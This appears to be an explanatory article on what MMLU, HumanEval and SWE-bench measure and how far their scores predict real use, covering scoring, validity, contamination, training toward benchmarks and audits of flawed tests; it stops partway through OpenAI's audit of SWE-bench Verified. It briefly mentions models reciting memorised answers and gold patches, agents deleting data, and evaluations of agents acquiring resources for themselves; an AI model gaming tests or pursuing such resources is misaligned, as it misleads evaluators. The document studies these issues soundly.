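# What MMLU, HumanEval and SWE-bench measure, and how far their scores predict behaviour in real use

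## What the three benchmarks ask and how they are scored

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), from 2020, consists of multiple-choice exam questions. HumanEval, from 2021, consists of short programming exercises. SWE-bench, from 2023, consists of bug reports and feature requests from real software projects, which a model must resolve by changing the project's code. AI companies have published scores on these tests when releasing new models, and customers and researchers have used the scores to decide which model is better and what work it can do.

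MMLU, HumanEval and SWE-bench differ a good deal in what they contain and in what counts as a correct answer. These are the first things that determine whether a score predicts how a model will behave in ordinary use, where instructions are often incomplete and nobody may be checking.

### MMLU

Language models learn from books, encyclopedias and websites on specialised subjects, but in 2020 most existing tests covered little of that material. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced a test meant to cover more of it. Students collected 15,908 questions by hand from free online sources, including practice questions for the US medical licensing examination. The questions span 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law, and each has four answer options. The test itself uses 14,079 of them, with at least 100 per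 subject, and the rest serve as worked examples and for tuning.

One MMLU question in high school mathematics is how many numbers there are in the list 25, 26, …, 100, with the options (A) 75, (B) 76, (C) 22 and (D) 23. The correct answer is B. Hendrycks and colleagues gave the model a prompt containing a line naming the subject, up to five example questions with their answers, the question itself and the word "Answer:". A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, so the researchers compared the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D and took the most probable one as the model's choice. The score is the percentage of questions for which that choice is correct.

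Hendrycks and colleagues made MMLU multiple choice because there was no standard way to measure the quality of free text. The format makes marking easy and consistent, but the score doesn't reflect how confident the model was in each answer. A model that gives B a probability of 26% and splits the rest evenly among the other options gets the same credit as one that gives B 99%. GPT-3's average confidence differed from its accuracy by as much as 24 percentage points, which the headline score doesn't show.

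Random guessing yields 25% on MMLU. Crowd workers without special training scored 34.5%. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated expert performance at 89.8%, using the results of top exam candidates where available and educated guesses otherwise. GPT-3 scored 43.9%.

### HumanEval and pass@k

Chen, Tworek and colleagues at OpenAI created HumanEval to test Codex, a model they had trained on public code (*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, 2021). Each of its 164 problems gives the opening line of a Python function and a docstring, which is a plain description of what the function should return, often with examples. The model writes the rest of the function. Chen and colleagues had the problems written by hand because the public code Codex learned from already contained solutions to many published exercises.

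One HumanEval problem is to add up the odd numbers in even positions of a list. For [5, 8, 7, 1] the answer is 12, because Python counts positions from zero, which puts 5 and 7 in even positions. The solution can be written in one line of code. The largest Codex model solved this problem in 17% of attempts. Its success rate was 90% on adding 1 to every number in a list, and 0.5% on reversing a cipher that rotates letters in groups of three.

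A program grades each attempt by running it against unit tests, which call the function with a given input and compare the result with the expected one. A problem has 7.7 tests on average, and the attempt must pass them all. Very different programs can compute the same thing, so comparing the attempt's text with a model answer would not work. For example, a solution that steps through the list position by position and one that reads `sum(x for x in lst[::2] if x % 2)` are both correct. Chen and colleagues tried a standard measure of textual similarity and found that correct and incorrect programs received overlapping scores. Because a faulty program may do damage when it runs, they ran every attempt in a sandbox, an environment isolated from the host computer and from nearly all network traffic.

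A model may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, so the score needs a rule for repeated attempts. The usual one is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. Chen and colleagues estimate it by drawing n attempts at a problem, where n is at least k, and counting the number c that pass:

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n, and C(n−c, k) is the number of those choices that contain only failures. Dividing the second number by the first gives the chance that k attempts picked at random all fail, and subtracting the result from 1 gives the chance that at least one succeeds. The benchmark score is the average of this chance of success over all problems.

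Suppose a model makes 10 attempts at a problem and 3 pass. Then pass@1 is 1 − 7/10, or 0.30, and pass@5 is 1 − C(7, 5)/C(10, 5) = 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92. Chen and colleagues show that computing pass@5 directly from the success rate, as 1 − 0.7⁵, gives a biased estimate, which here is 0.83. They drew 200 attempts per problem to keep their own estimate steady.

The same ten attempts score 30% or 92%, depending on k. The higher figure is only useful to someone who can tell the good attempt from the bad ones. Codex passed 28.8% of HumanEval at pass@1 and 70.2% with 100 attempts per problem. After further training on stand-alone functions, it passed 77.5% with 100 attempts, but only 44.5% when Chen and colleagues submitted one attempt per problem, choosing the one to which the model had assigned the highest average probability. A programmer who accepts a suggestion in an editor also has no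 hidden tests for sorting the attempts, so pass@1 is the more informative headline score. For unattended work, the stricter pass^k, the chance that all of k attempts succeed, matters even more.

### SWE-bench

HumanEval problems are self-contained and take a few lines to solve. Professional programming mostly means changing large programs that other people wrote. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built *SWE-bench* to test this kind of work, using material from GitHub, the website where many open-source projects keep their code. GitHub users report bugs and request features in "issues". A developer responds with a "pull request", a proposed change to the code, which the project's maintainers may then merge.

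To build SWE-bench, Jimenez and colleagues gathered about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept merged pull requests that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests before and after each change and kept only the cases where at least one test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks. The human-written change that originally solved a task is called its gold patch. On average, the issue is 195 words long, the project has about 3,000 files and 438,000 lines, and the gold patch changes 33 lines.

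A short example comes from SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics. Its function `kernS`, which turns text into a mathematical expression, crashed when given "(2*x)/(x-1)" because the code referred to a variable that had no value yet. The model receives the issue report describing this crash and the whole of SymPy as it stood before the repair. It does not receive the test, which calls `kernS` on the same text and checks that the result equals 2*x/(x-1). That test failed on the old code and must now pass. Other tests that passed on the old code must still pass, to guard against a repair that breaks something else; the median task has 51 of these. The score is the percentage of tasks on which every test passes.

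Models now attempt these tasks as agents, acting in steps through tools such as a command line. The software that gives a model its tools, instructions and memory is called the scaffold. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes the research group's own runs. The group starts a bare Linux environment without network access and deletes the part of the project's version history that contains the human fix. The prompt includes the issue, a spending limit and an instruction not to change the tests. The model issues a command, reads the output and issues another until it stops or exceeds the limit, and the hidden tests run only after that.

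A SWE-bench score therefore measures a model and its scaffold together. In 2024, GPT-4 scored anywhere from 2.7% to 28.3% on a 300-task subset, depending on the scaffold. The spread has since narrowed but remains. The evaluation company Vals AI tested GPT 5.5 in three set-ups, and its *SWE-bench Verified* lists scores of 82.6% with a minimal scaffold that offers only a command line, 76.4% with Codex (now the name of an OpenAI coding tool) and 76.2% with Factory, a rival tool.

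### How reviewers produced SWE-bench Verified

Collecting tasks automatically lets in some flawed ones. In one task from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, the issue reports that a function ignores one of its settings. To pass the hidden test, the model's fix must produce a warning with the exact wording that the project's developers settled on in a discussion the model never receives. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives this as an example of a task that is nearly impossible to pass, and explains how the company worked with the SWE-bench team to remove such tasks.

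OpenAI recruited 93 developers with Python experience and drew 1,699 tasks at random. Three developers independently reviewed each task. They rated, from 0 to 3, how underspecified the issue was and how far the tests would reject valid solutions. They also estimated how long the fix would take and could flag any other serious fault. OpenAI used the highest of the three ratings, so a 2 or 3 from a single reviewer was enough to remove a task. Reviewers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for unclear issues and 61.1% for unfair tests. Including those with other faults, OpenAI removed 68.3% of the tasks. It chose 500 of the roughly 540 remaining, keeping as many of the tasks with long estimated fix times as it could.

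The company acknowledged that such a strict rule probably removed some sound tasks. The new set was still a fairer test. GPT-4o scored 33.2% on it, compared with 16% on the original. Scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, so the gain did not come only from an easier mix of tasks. Later audits still found faulty tests among the 500 tasks.

Brand and Denain (2025) observe in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* that the filter also favours clearly described issues with one well-defined solution, while engineers' daily work is often messier. Reviewers judged that about 91% of the 500 tasks would each take an experienced engineer an hour or less. About 87% are bug fixes, and nearly half come from one project, the web framework Django. It was reasonable to remove vague bug reports so that grading would be fair, but such reports are common in software work, and the benchmark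 can provide very little evidence about how a model handles them.

### The label "knowledge test"

Of the three benchmarks, MMLU best fits the description "knowledge test", which people sometimes apply to all three. Such a test measures what a model has stored and reveals little about what it can do. Hendrycks and colleagues designed MMLU to measure knowledge that a model acquires in pretraining, its first and largest round of training on text. Some questions, however, also require working something out. GPT-3 could recite the rule for the order of operations in arithmetic, but it completed "(1 + 1) × 2 =" with 3. Nine of its ten weakest subjects were heavy in mathematics or calculation.

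HumanEval requires a model to know Python and common programming techniques, but also to follow an unfamiliar description and put the steps together in the right order. Codex did worse as descriptions combined more operations, which is hard to explain by a lack of knowledge. The prompt contains all the information about the task, so the model doesn't have to search for any.

Much of the work in SWE-bench is finding the code that needs to change. Jimenez and colleagues measured this with Claude 2, a 2023 model that received selected files in its prompt and had no tools. When a keyword search chose the files, Claude 2 resolved 1.96% of the tasks. When the researchers gave it exactly the files that the human developers had edited, it resolved 4.8%. When they trimmed those files to the edited lines and their surroundings, it resolved 5.9%, which still left 94% unsolved. The scores are out of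 date, but the experiment separates finding the code from repairing it, and shows that failures to find the right code kept Claude 2 from solving more than half of the tasks it could otherwise solve. *The Benchmark Meaning Gap*, from JetBrains Research, warns that a good score may also partly reflect skill in using the particular scaffold.

Memory can still help models on SWE-bench, because its projects are public. OpenAI reported in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that leading models could recite gold patches or details of some tasks from training. This problem arose as the test aged. The format itself does not require recall, so the objection that benchmarks only test knowledge applies to MMLU much more than to SWE-bench.

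### What the three have in common

SWE-bench is far closer to real work than MMLU, but it still resembles an exam. Every model gets the same tasks, and each answer is checked against the correct letter or a set of tests. Each SWE-bench task also has a gold patch, a fix known to work, so a solution always exists. In real use, a person may ask for something that is impossible or that nobody should do.

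A model taking SWE-bench also can't ask anyone for clarification, and it would get no credit for a good question. A developer who read the scikit-learn issue might well ask the maintainers whether they had intended the odd behaviour, but the model does best to choose the most likely interpretation and proceed.

Finally, a wrong action does no lasting harm in these benchmarks. A wrong letter in MMLU loses one point. HumanEval runs programs in a sandbox so that a bad one cannot alter anything outside it. SWE-bench runs its tests on the final code in a disposable environment, so an agent that deleted half the project and then restored it would receive the same mark as one that changed a single line. On a company's live database, a deletion like that would cause an outage and might lose the data permanently.

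Fixed tasks with automatic marking let different laboratories check each other's numbers, and isolation is the responsible way to run untested code. Brand and Denain wrote in 2025, when the best systems were still well short of full marks, that saturation of SWE-bench Verified would be strong evidence that models can fix small and medium-sized issues in Python projects on their own. That would be a substantial finding, and it is more specific than most claims people base on the score.

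How far it extends beyond such fixes is less clear. *Vibe Coding* (Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues, 2026) reviews the research on AI-assisted programming and concludes that success depends less on a task's difficulty than on whether something can check the result. It argues that because benchmarks contain only checkable work, their scores rise steeply and overstate what the same systems deliver elsewhere. This conclusion is an interpretation of many separate studies; the paper includes no experiment that varied checkability and held the rest constant.

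### Where scores stand in late 2026

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer distinguishes between them. HumanEval has been saturated for some time. Michels and colleagues report that leading models score 95% or more, and they attribute most of the remaining errors to faults in the problems.

SWE-bench Verified followed in 2026. On 1 September, Vals AI listed Claude Opus 5 at 97.0%, DeepSeek V4 Pro at 96.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 96.2%. The seventh-placed model scored 95.0%, solving ten fewer tasks than the first. Even on tasks that reviewers had expected to take one to four hours, the top three models resolved between 90% and 100%. Vals AI has archived the benchmark and no longer runs it on new models. OpenAI had stopped reporting scores on it in February, citing faulty tests and contamination (the presence of test tasks or their answers in training data),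 and Epoch AI now marks it as "Flawed".

MMLU is no longer prominent either. The results tables in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, from September 2026, do not include MMLU, HumanEval or SWE-bench Verified. The most similar benchmark to MMLU in those tables is GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. Scores on it are also close to the maximum, with Astra at 96.0% and the five models it is compared with between 92.6% and 95.3%.

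Coding has more replacements, and they are more varied. Berndt, Ralph and colleagues (2026) found nine coding benchmarks in the evaluation reports for GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon (*Construct Validity of Coding Benchmarks for LLM-based Agentic Coding Tools*). Only DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench appear in all three reports. Besides those in the table, the nine include SWE-bench Pro, which extends the SWE-bench approach to longer tasks; a version of SWE-bench with images; and FrontierCode, which grades whether a maintainer would accept the change.

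| Benchmark | What it contains | How it is marked |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | 113 tasks, newly written by people, for 91 open-source projects | Hand-written tests of the program's behaviour |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 66 complex tasks at a command line | Share of tasks resolved |
| FrontierSWE | 34 tasks, including scientific computing and AI research | Automatic verifiers |
| SWE-Atlas | 284 tasks: questions about code, test writing, restructuring | Automatic checks and written criteria |
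| SWE-bench Multilingual | 300 GitHub issues in nine programming languages | Tests, as in SWE-bench |
| Vibe Code Bench | 100 descriptions of web applications to build | Scripted use of the finished application in a browser |

Newer benchmarks leave more room for scores to improve. GPT-6 Astra, for example, scored 74.1% on DeepSWE and 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0. Some also relax a restriction of the older tests. SWE-Atlas, for instance, deliberately includes underspecified tasks. The way scores are calculated has changed less. Of the eight benchmarks that Berndt and colleagues could analyse in detail, seven still report a pass rate, the share of tasks on which the model's work met the criteria.

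Many comparisons now combine several tests into one index. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (Max, Default Fallback) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* gives that model, released in November 2026, a score of 65 on the firm's Intelligence Index, the highest of 74 models; the median for comparable models is 40. Companies also point to finished work. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) cites software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible and a formalised proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that took 30 hours. These examples come from real projects, but companies choose which ones to announce, and the examples don't show how often a model fails. The SWE-bench team has meanwhile moved on to larger tasks with ProgramBench, released in May 2026, which tests whether a model can write a whole program from scratch.

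## What can be inferred from a test score

*Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) describes a hypothetical organisation deciding whether to give 5,000 engineers a coding assistant called DevAssist. The vendor reports 89% on pass@k and says that engineers close tickets 32% faster. The organisation decides to deploy it based on such figures.

The vendor's figure leaves out k, so DevAssist might succeed nearly every time or need many attempts. But even a clear pass@1 score needs a good deal of help to become a prediction. Getting from "scored 90%" to "will do well here" takes five steps, each with its own assumption:

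1. The model passed 90% of the test's tasks, so it did 90% of them properly. This assumes that the marking is right.
2. It would succeed on about 90% of new tasks like these. This assumes that the test has enough tasks, that they are a fair sample of their kind, and that the model had not already seen the answers.
3. It is therefore good at programming. This assumes that success on these tasks reflects a general ability.
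4. It will succeed on about 90% of the organisation's own tasks. This assumes that the organisation has the same kinds of task in similar proportions, and that the model does as well on each kind as it did in the test.
5. The organisation can therefore rely on it. This assumes that people will notice the failures and can repair them cheaply.

Chance is the easiest source of error to quantify. If a model scores 90% on 500 independent tasks, the 95% margin of error is about 2.6 percentage points either way. For the same score on HumanEval's 164 problems, it is about 4.6 points. More tasks of the same kind would shrink the margin, but they wouldn't correct a faulty answer key or make the test more like the work an organisation wants the model to do.

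An organisation doesn't need to know whether a model is "good at programming" in general if it tests the model on a fair sample of its own tasks and marks the results correctly.

### Content, construct and predictive validity

In measurement theory, validity is the extent to which evidence supports a conclusion drawn from a score. For example, a firm that wants an agent to maintain its payroll software might look up scores on SWE-bench Verified and conclude that a high-scoring agent would do the job well. That conclusion is valid to the extent that evidence links scores on the benchmark to performance on that kind of work.

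Content validity is the extent to which a test's tasks cover the work in question. SWE-bench Verified consists mostly of bug fixes in open-source Python projects. The firm's engineers fix bugs too, but they also move data between systems, close security holes and spend weeks building new features. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a test of issue fixing may be weak evidence about these other kinds of work. It recommends choosing test tasks that match the intended use, for example by drawing them from a company's own past requests and accepted changes, though it acknowledges that the evidence for this practice is limited.

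Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. A high pass rate on a coding test might reflect a general ability to engineer software, or a narrower skill at writing small patches for well-known projects. One way to find out is to check whether scores agree more closely with scores on other tests of the same ability than with scores on tests of different abilities. AI benchmarks don't always follow this pattern. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) found that one social bias test's ranking of models was closer to the rankings from reasoning tests than to those from other bias tests.

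Predictive validity is how well scores predict a later outcome that matters. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) defines it for AI as whether a score predicts performance in real deployment. To check it, the firm could have several models with known scores work on the payroll software, then count the changes from each model that reviewers accept and nobody has to undo in the next three months. If the models with higher scores make more of these lasting changes, the score has predictive validity for this work.

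A test can have one of these three without the others. A test that covers only bug fixing may still predict performance on other tasks if the models that fix bugs best are also best at those tasks. A consistent test can still mislead, because a benchmark may produce the same score every time while leaving out much of what it is meant to measure (*EvalSafetyGap*, 2026). Validity also depends on what is being inferred from the score. The same score may be good evidence that a model can fix bugs in Django but poor evidence that it can run a payroll system.

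### How often benchmark designers provide evidence of validity

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed what benchmark designers had done to support their claims. The review started with 46,114 papers from leading machine learning and language processing conferences, published up to 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model narrowed those to 522. A team of 29 experts then selected the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. For each benchmark, the experts answered 21 questions about what it was meant to measure, its tasks, its scoring and the conclusions its designers drew.

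Most of the papers (78%) defined what they were measuring, but almost half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 53% of the papers offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to, and 31% compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting. When comparing models, 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests, although the margin of error for a simple pass rate is easy to calculate.

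The review records only what designers reported, and a benchmark may be valid even if nobody has argued for it, so the review can't show how many of the benchmarks are bad. The judgments were also somewhat subjective. On the 46 papers that two experts read, agreement was 0.52, where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. Bean and colleagues left out benchmarks that companies publish without going through a conference, including some that appear in model announcements today.

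Berndt and colleagues looked at those announcements in October 2026 and found nine coding benchmarks. One of the researchers, assisted by a language model, went through the original publications and noted which ability each benchmark is supposed to measure and how its score is calculated from the results. The announcement of FrontierSWE contained too little information to analyse. Of the other eight publications, only those for DeepSWE and SWE-bench Multilingual state the ability explicitly. The researchers had to infer it for the remaining six benchmarks, for example "software development capability" for SWE-bench Pro.

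This omission matters because readers can't judge whether the tasks cover an ability that nobody has named. Berndt and colleagues also argue that code which passes its tests is evidence that a model can implement a described change, but not necessarily that it can work out what users require, design a system or review other people's code. They present these as threats to validity and say they have not established that any benchmark is invalid. Their preliminary study did not audit the designers' own validation work or compare scores with results in companies.

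### How the mix of tasks changes a score

Poor coverage can make a large difference even when the marking is perfect. In an invented example, a model succeeds on 90% of clear tasks and 20% of ambiguous ones. If 90% of the tasks in a test are clear, the model scores

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.83, or 83%.

At a workplace where only 40% of the tasks are clear, its success rate is

0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.48, or 48%.

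The model is exactly as good at each kind of task as before, and only the proportions have changed. (Experiments have to establish how much ambiguity really lowers success.)

There is a limit to how far a change of proportions can move the average. It depends on the total variation distance between the two mixes, which is the share of tasks that one would have to swap to turn one mix into the other. To calculate it, take the difference between the two shares for each kind of task, add up the differences and halve the sum. In the example, the share of clear tasks differs by 0.5 and so does the share of ambiguous ones, so the distance is (0.5 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.5. If the success rate for each kind of task stays fixed, then

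|test average − workplace average| ≤ total variation distance.

This is because swapping a task can at worst replace a certain success with a certain failure, so if half the tasks change, the average can fall by at most 50 points. Someone who knew only the 83% score and the two mixes could conclude that the model will succeed at least 33% of the time at this workplace, which is not a very useful guarantee. The guarantee would be stronger if they also knew that all the success rates lie between 20% and 90%. Each swap could then lower the expected number of successes by at most 0.7, and the largest possible drop in the average would be 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35, which is exactly the drop from 83% to 48%.

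The limit is of little use for kinds of task that the test lacks. Suppose 30% of a firm's work is database migrations, which the test doesn't contain, and the model succeeds on 90% of the rest. Its overall success rate could be anywhere from 63%, if it fails at every migration, to 93%, if it succeeds at them all. If the firm did nothing but migrations, the distance would be 1 and the success rate could be anything from 0% to 100%. It may still be reasonable to expect a model that fixes bugs well to be decent at migrations, but that expectation depends on experience of which skills tend to go together, not on the score alone.

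If a benchmark reported results for each kind of task, a firm could reweight the average to match its own mix of tasks, but the necessary labels are often missing. Of the seven benchmarks whose task data Berndt and colleagues could compare, four recorded the programming language of each task and only two recorded its difficulty.

Recalculation also works only if the success rates stay the same outside the test, which they may not. A change of scaffold alone can lower them, as it did for GPT 5.5 in Vals AI's runs.

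### What a clean record shows about rare disasters

A pass rate counts every failure equally, but for a firm whose agents work on live data, one deleted database may be worse than a hundred failed bug fixes. If a model has completed 500 independent tasks without a disaster, its disaster rate could still be as high as about 0.6% (the 95% upper confidence bound).

If the chance of a disaster on each task is p, the chance of getting through all 500 without one is (1 − p)^500. The upper limit on p at 95% confidence is the value that makes this chance 5%. For n tasks, that value is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), a formula that *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives for side effects in small medical trials. For 500 tasks, it is 0.597%. The rule of three approximates it as 3/n, which gives 0.6%.

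Multiplying a rate by the number of tasks gives a number of incidents, a method that *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) applies to harmful answers. At 1,000 tasks a day, a rate of 0.6% means six disasters a day. The clean record is compatible with that figure but also with no disasters at all, so the upper limit shouldn't be mistaken for an estimate. Drug regulators use the same rule for side effects that no trial participant has had, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that the rule can make these side effects look more common than they are.

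Ruling out even moderately rare disasters takes a great many test tasks. To show with 95% confidence that a model handling 1,000 tasks a day causes at most one disaster a year on average, a firm would need to run about 1.1 million test tasks without a disaster.

This assumes that the test tasks are independent, that they resemble the real work and that the test would detect any disaster. None of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified involves live data that an agent could destroy, so even a perfect score sets no upper limit on how often an agent would destroy such data in real use.

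Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that tests usually contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models answer billions a day. A test can therefore miss rare failures even if its mix of queries matches real use. To address this, they estimate the probability that each query produces harmful behaviour, instead of checking once whether it does, and use the highest probabilities in a small sample to predict the highest in a larger one. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. This is much better than waiting for a failure to occur, but the small sample still has to come from the same mix of queries as the large one.

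When a task has several steps, what can be inferred from a clean record also depends on what happens after a failure. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) analyse tests of whether an agent could carry out a dangerous project, such as acquiring resources for itself. Suppose the project has four steps and the agent has failed ten times out of ten at each. If each failure sends the agent back to the beginning, evaluators can say with 97.5% confidence that it has at most a 1% chance of completing the whole project within 185 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, they can say this for only 10 attempts. Both figures assume that the agent is no more likely to succeed at a step in real use than in the test, and Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues stress that the test does not check this.

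### Why models with equal scores can behave differently

Two models with the same score may behave very differently on work that differs from the test. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, explain why with an epidemic forecast. In the early weeks, infections grow exponentially, at a rate equal to the transmission rate minus the recovery rate. Suppose they grow at 0.2 a day. The transmission rate could be 0.3 a day with people infectious for ten days (0.3 − 1/10), or 0.7 a day with people infectious for two days (0.7 − 1/2). Both fit the early data perfectly, but in the standard model of epidemics, the share of the population infected at once peaks at 30% in the first case and below 5% in the second.

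More data from the early weeks wouldn't help us choose between the two forecasts, because they agree about those weeks. Machine learning has the same difficulty. Training can arrive at many different solutions that do equally well on the test data, and accidents such as the random numbers used at the start determine which one it finds. D'Amour and colleagues call this underspecification, meaning that the data and the test don't determine which solution the model learns, not that the model was given vague instructions.

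Researchers trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in the random seed, the number that determines the random choices made in training. The copies scored almost the same on the standard test, with an average accuracy of 75.9% and a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the test images, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's score on the standard test did little to predict its score on the pixelated images.

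The same thing happened with ten models for detecting eye disease in diabetic patients. They performed similarly on pictures from the types of camera used in training, but their performance differed more on pictures from another type.

These effect sizes come from image classifiers of 2020 and shouldn't be applied to today's agents. But the argument only requires that different solutions can earn the same score, which is easy to imagine with coding agents. One agent might always back up data before deleting it and another might never do so, but both pass SWE-bench's tests if their code is correct. Telling them apart requires testing that behaviour directly. D'Amour and colleagues also recommend such checks, which they call stress tests.

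### Training towards a benchmark

A score that once predicted performance well can stop doing so when developers start to aim for it. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in a 1975 article on monetary policy that statistical regularities tend to break down when people use them for control.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes several ways a measure can become misleading when people optimise for it, and two of them apply readily to benchmarks, even without cheating or leaked answers. First, a developer who tries many versions of a model and keeps the one with the highest score will tend to pick a version that was partly lucky, so its score exaggerates its ability. Second, strong optimisation can produce a model unlike those for which the score was a good guide. Among models with broad training, those that fix GitHub issues well may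 also be good at other programming, but training a model on thousands of examples of issue fixing may improve only that skill.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which raising the measure further does not advance the real goal, from a strong form, in which it harms that goal. Which form applies depends on how often the measure and the goal are very far apart.

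*Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues, 2026) looked for such effects in seven public models trained on records of agents fixing issues. The seven scored between 13 and 33 points higher on SWE-bench Verified than the models they started from. The researchers then tested them on three other kinds of task from Django, the project that supplies almost half of SWE-bench Verified: writing a missing function, completing a half-written one and repairing a broken one. They also used LiveCodeBench, a set of self-contained programming problems. If the training had improved programming in general, scores on the Django tasks in particular should have risen.

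The specially trained models did worse in 18 of the 28 comparisons (seven models on four tests) and better in 10. SWE-agent-LM-32B rose from 7.0% to 40.2% on SWE-bench Verified, but its success rate at repairing broken functions fell from 47.4% to 40.1%. Many of the other changes were small, and each came from a single run, so for most of the models the results fit the weak form of Goodhart's law better than the strong one. Two models did much worse on some tests, partly because they no longer always followed the instructions.

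These were fairly small open models that their developers had trained for one purpose. Leading companies train models for many kinds of work at once and report results on a wider range of tests, so such a narrow gain is less likely. Shibaev and colleagues accept that a large gap in scores, such as between a small model and a leading one, usually reflects a real difference in ability. They object to using the test to choose between models with similar scores, especially when developers have trained one of them for it.

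## Audits of questions, answer keys and tests

Any conclusion from a benchmark score assumes that the marking is right and that the model had not already seen the answers. Researchers have checked both assumptions for MMLU, HumanEval and SWE-bench by rereading questions, adding tests and trying to get models to recite answers. They found faults in all three, some of which make scores too low and others too high.

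### Wrong answers in MMLU

In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) drew 100 questions at random from each of MMLU's 57 subjects. Fourteen experts checked whether each question was clear, whether exactly one option was correct and whether the answer key named that option. Where possible, they traced the question to its source. The result is MMLU-Redux, a set of 5,700 questions with a label for each kind of error.

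More than 9% of the sampled MMLU questions had an error. Errors were more common in subjects with fewer questions, so the estimate for MMLU as a whole is lower, at 6.49%. Virology was the worst subject, with errors in 57% of the sampled questions, most often a wrong answer in the key. One econometrics question refers to an "equation 16" that it doesn't include. In formal logic, the key for one question marks (F ∧ L) ∧ ¬C as right and F ∧ L ∧ ¬C as wrong, although the two formulas mean the same thing. MMLU's creators miscopied some chemistry questions from the source, turning part of the question into option A and losing the original option D.

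A model that knew every answer would therefore score about 94% on MMLU, plus whatever it gained by guessing the expected answer to faulty questions. The errors also affected rankings. Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, came 16th in virology on all the questions but shared first place on the sound ones. However, only 43 sound virology questions remained, and a single question separated first place (93%) from fifth (91%).

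In professional law and formal logic, some models scored at least as well on the faulty questions as on the sound ones. Gema and colleagues suggest that these models may have memorised the answer key, including its mistakes. The scores are only weak evidence of this, because a model can often guess the expected answer to a question that is merely unclear. For example, many of the law questions are based on US law but don't specify it.

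In June 2026, Anthropic published a system card (a company's report on its tests of a new model) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It has a section on a multilingual version of MMLU but none on the original. OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Astra also have no section on the original.

### Missing tests in HumanEval

HumanEval has so few tests per problem that wrong programs could pass them. One problem asks for the elements that two lists have in common, in sorted order. ChatGPT's program sorted them correctly but then converted the result to a set, a Python data type that doesn't preserve order. The program passed the original tests because their numbers happened to come out in the right order, but it fails when both lists are [6, 8, 1].

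Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, built a tool called EvalPlus to find such mistakes. ChatGPT first proposed about 30 difficult inputs for each problem. The tool then made many small changes to them, such as adding 1 to a number or repeating an item in a list, and compared each program's output with that of a correct solution. The expanded benchmark, HumanEval+, averages 764 tests per problem.

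On the new tests, GPT-4's score fell from 88.4% to 76.2%, and ChatGPT's from 73.2% to 63.4%. Phind-CodeLlama, an open model, went from two points behind ChatGPT to almost four points ahead. The choice of tests mattered more than their number. When Liu and colleagues kept only about 16 tests per problem, chosen largely because they caught other models' mistakes, GPT-4 scored 78.0%, nearly as low as with all 764.

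HumanEval's reference solutions were faulty for 18 of its 164 problems. One was supposed to recognise valid dates but rejected 31 December 1999 because its author had left out a pair of brackets. None of the original tests exposed the mistake.

Researchers still use HumanEval+. *daVinci-LLM* (2026) uses it as one of the tests in a study of pretraining, and *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) uses it to study how the wording of a prompt affects the code. Both uses are reasonable, since an experiment that compares versions of one model or prompt needs a test that is consistent and quick to run.

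### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

The developers who reviewed SWE-bench Verified in 2024 tried to remove unfair tasks. By early 2026, progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the remaining failures were caused by the models or the tasks, OpenAI selected the 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers independently reviewed each task, and another team checked every fault they reported.

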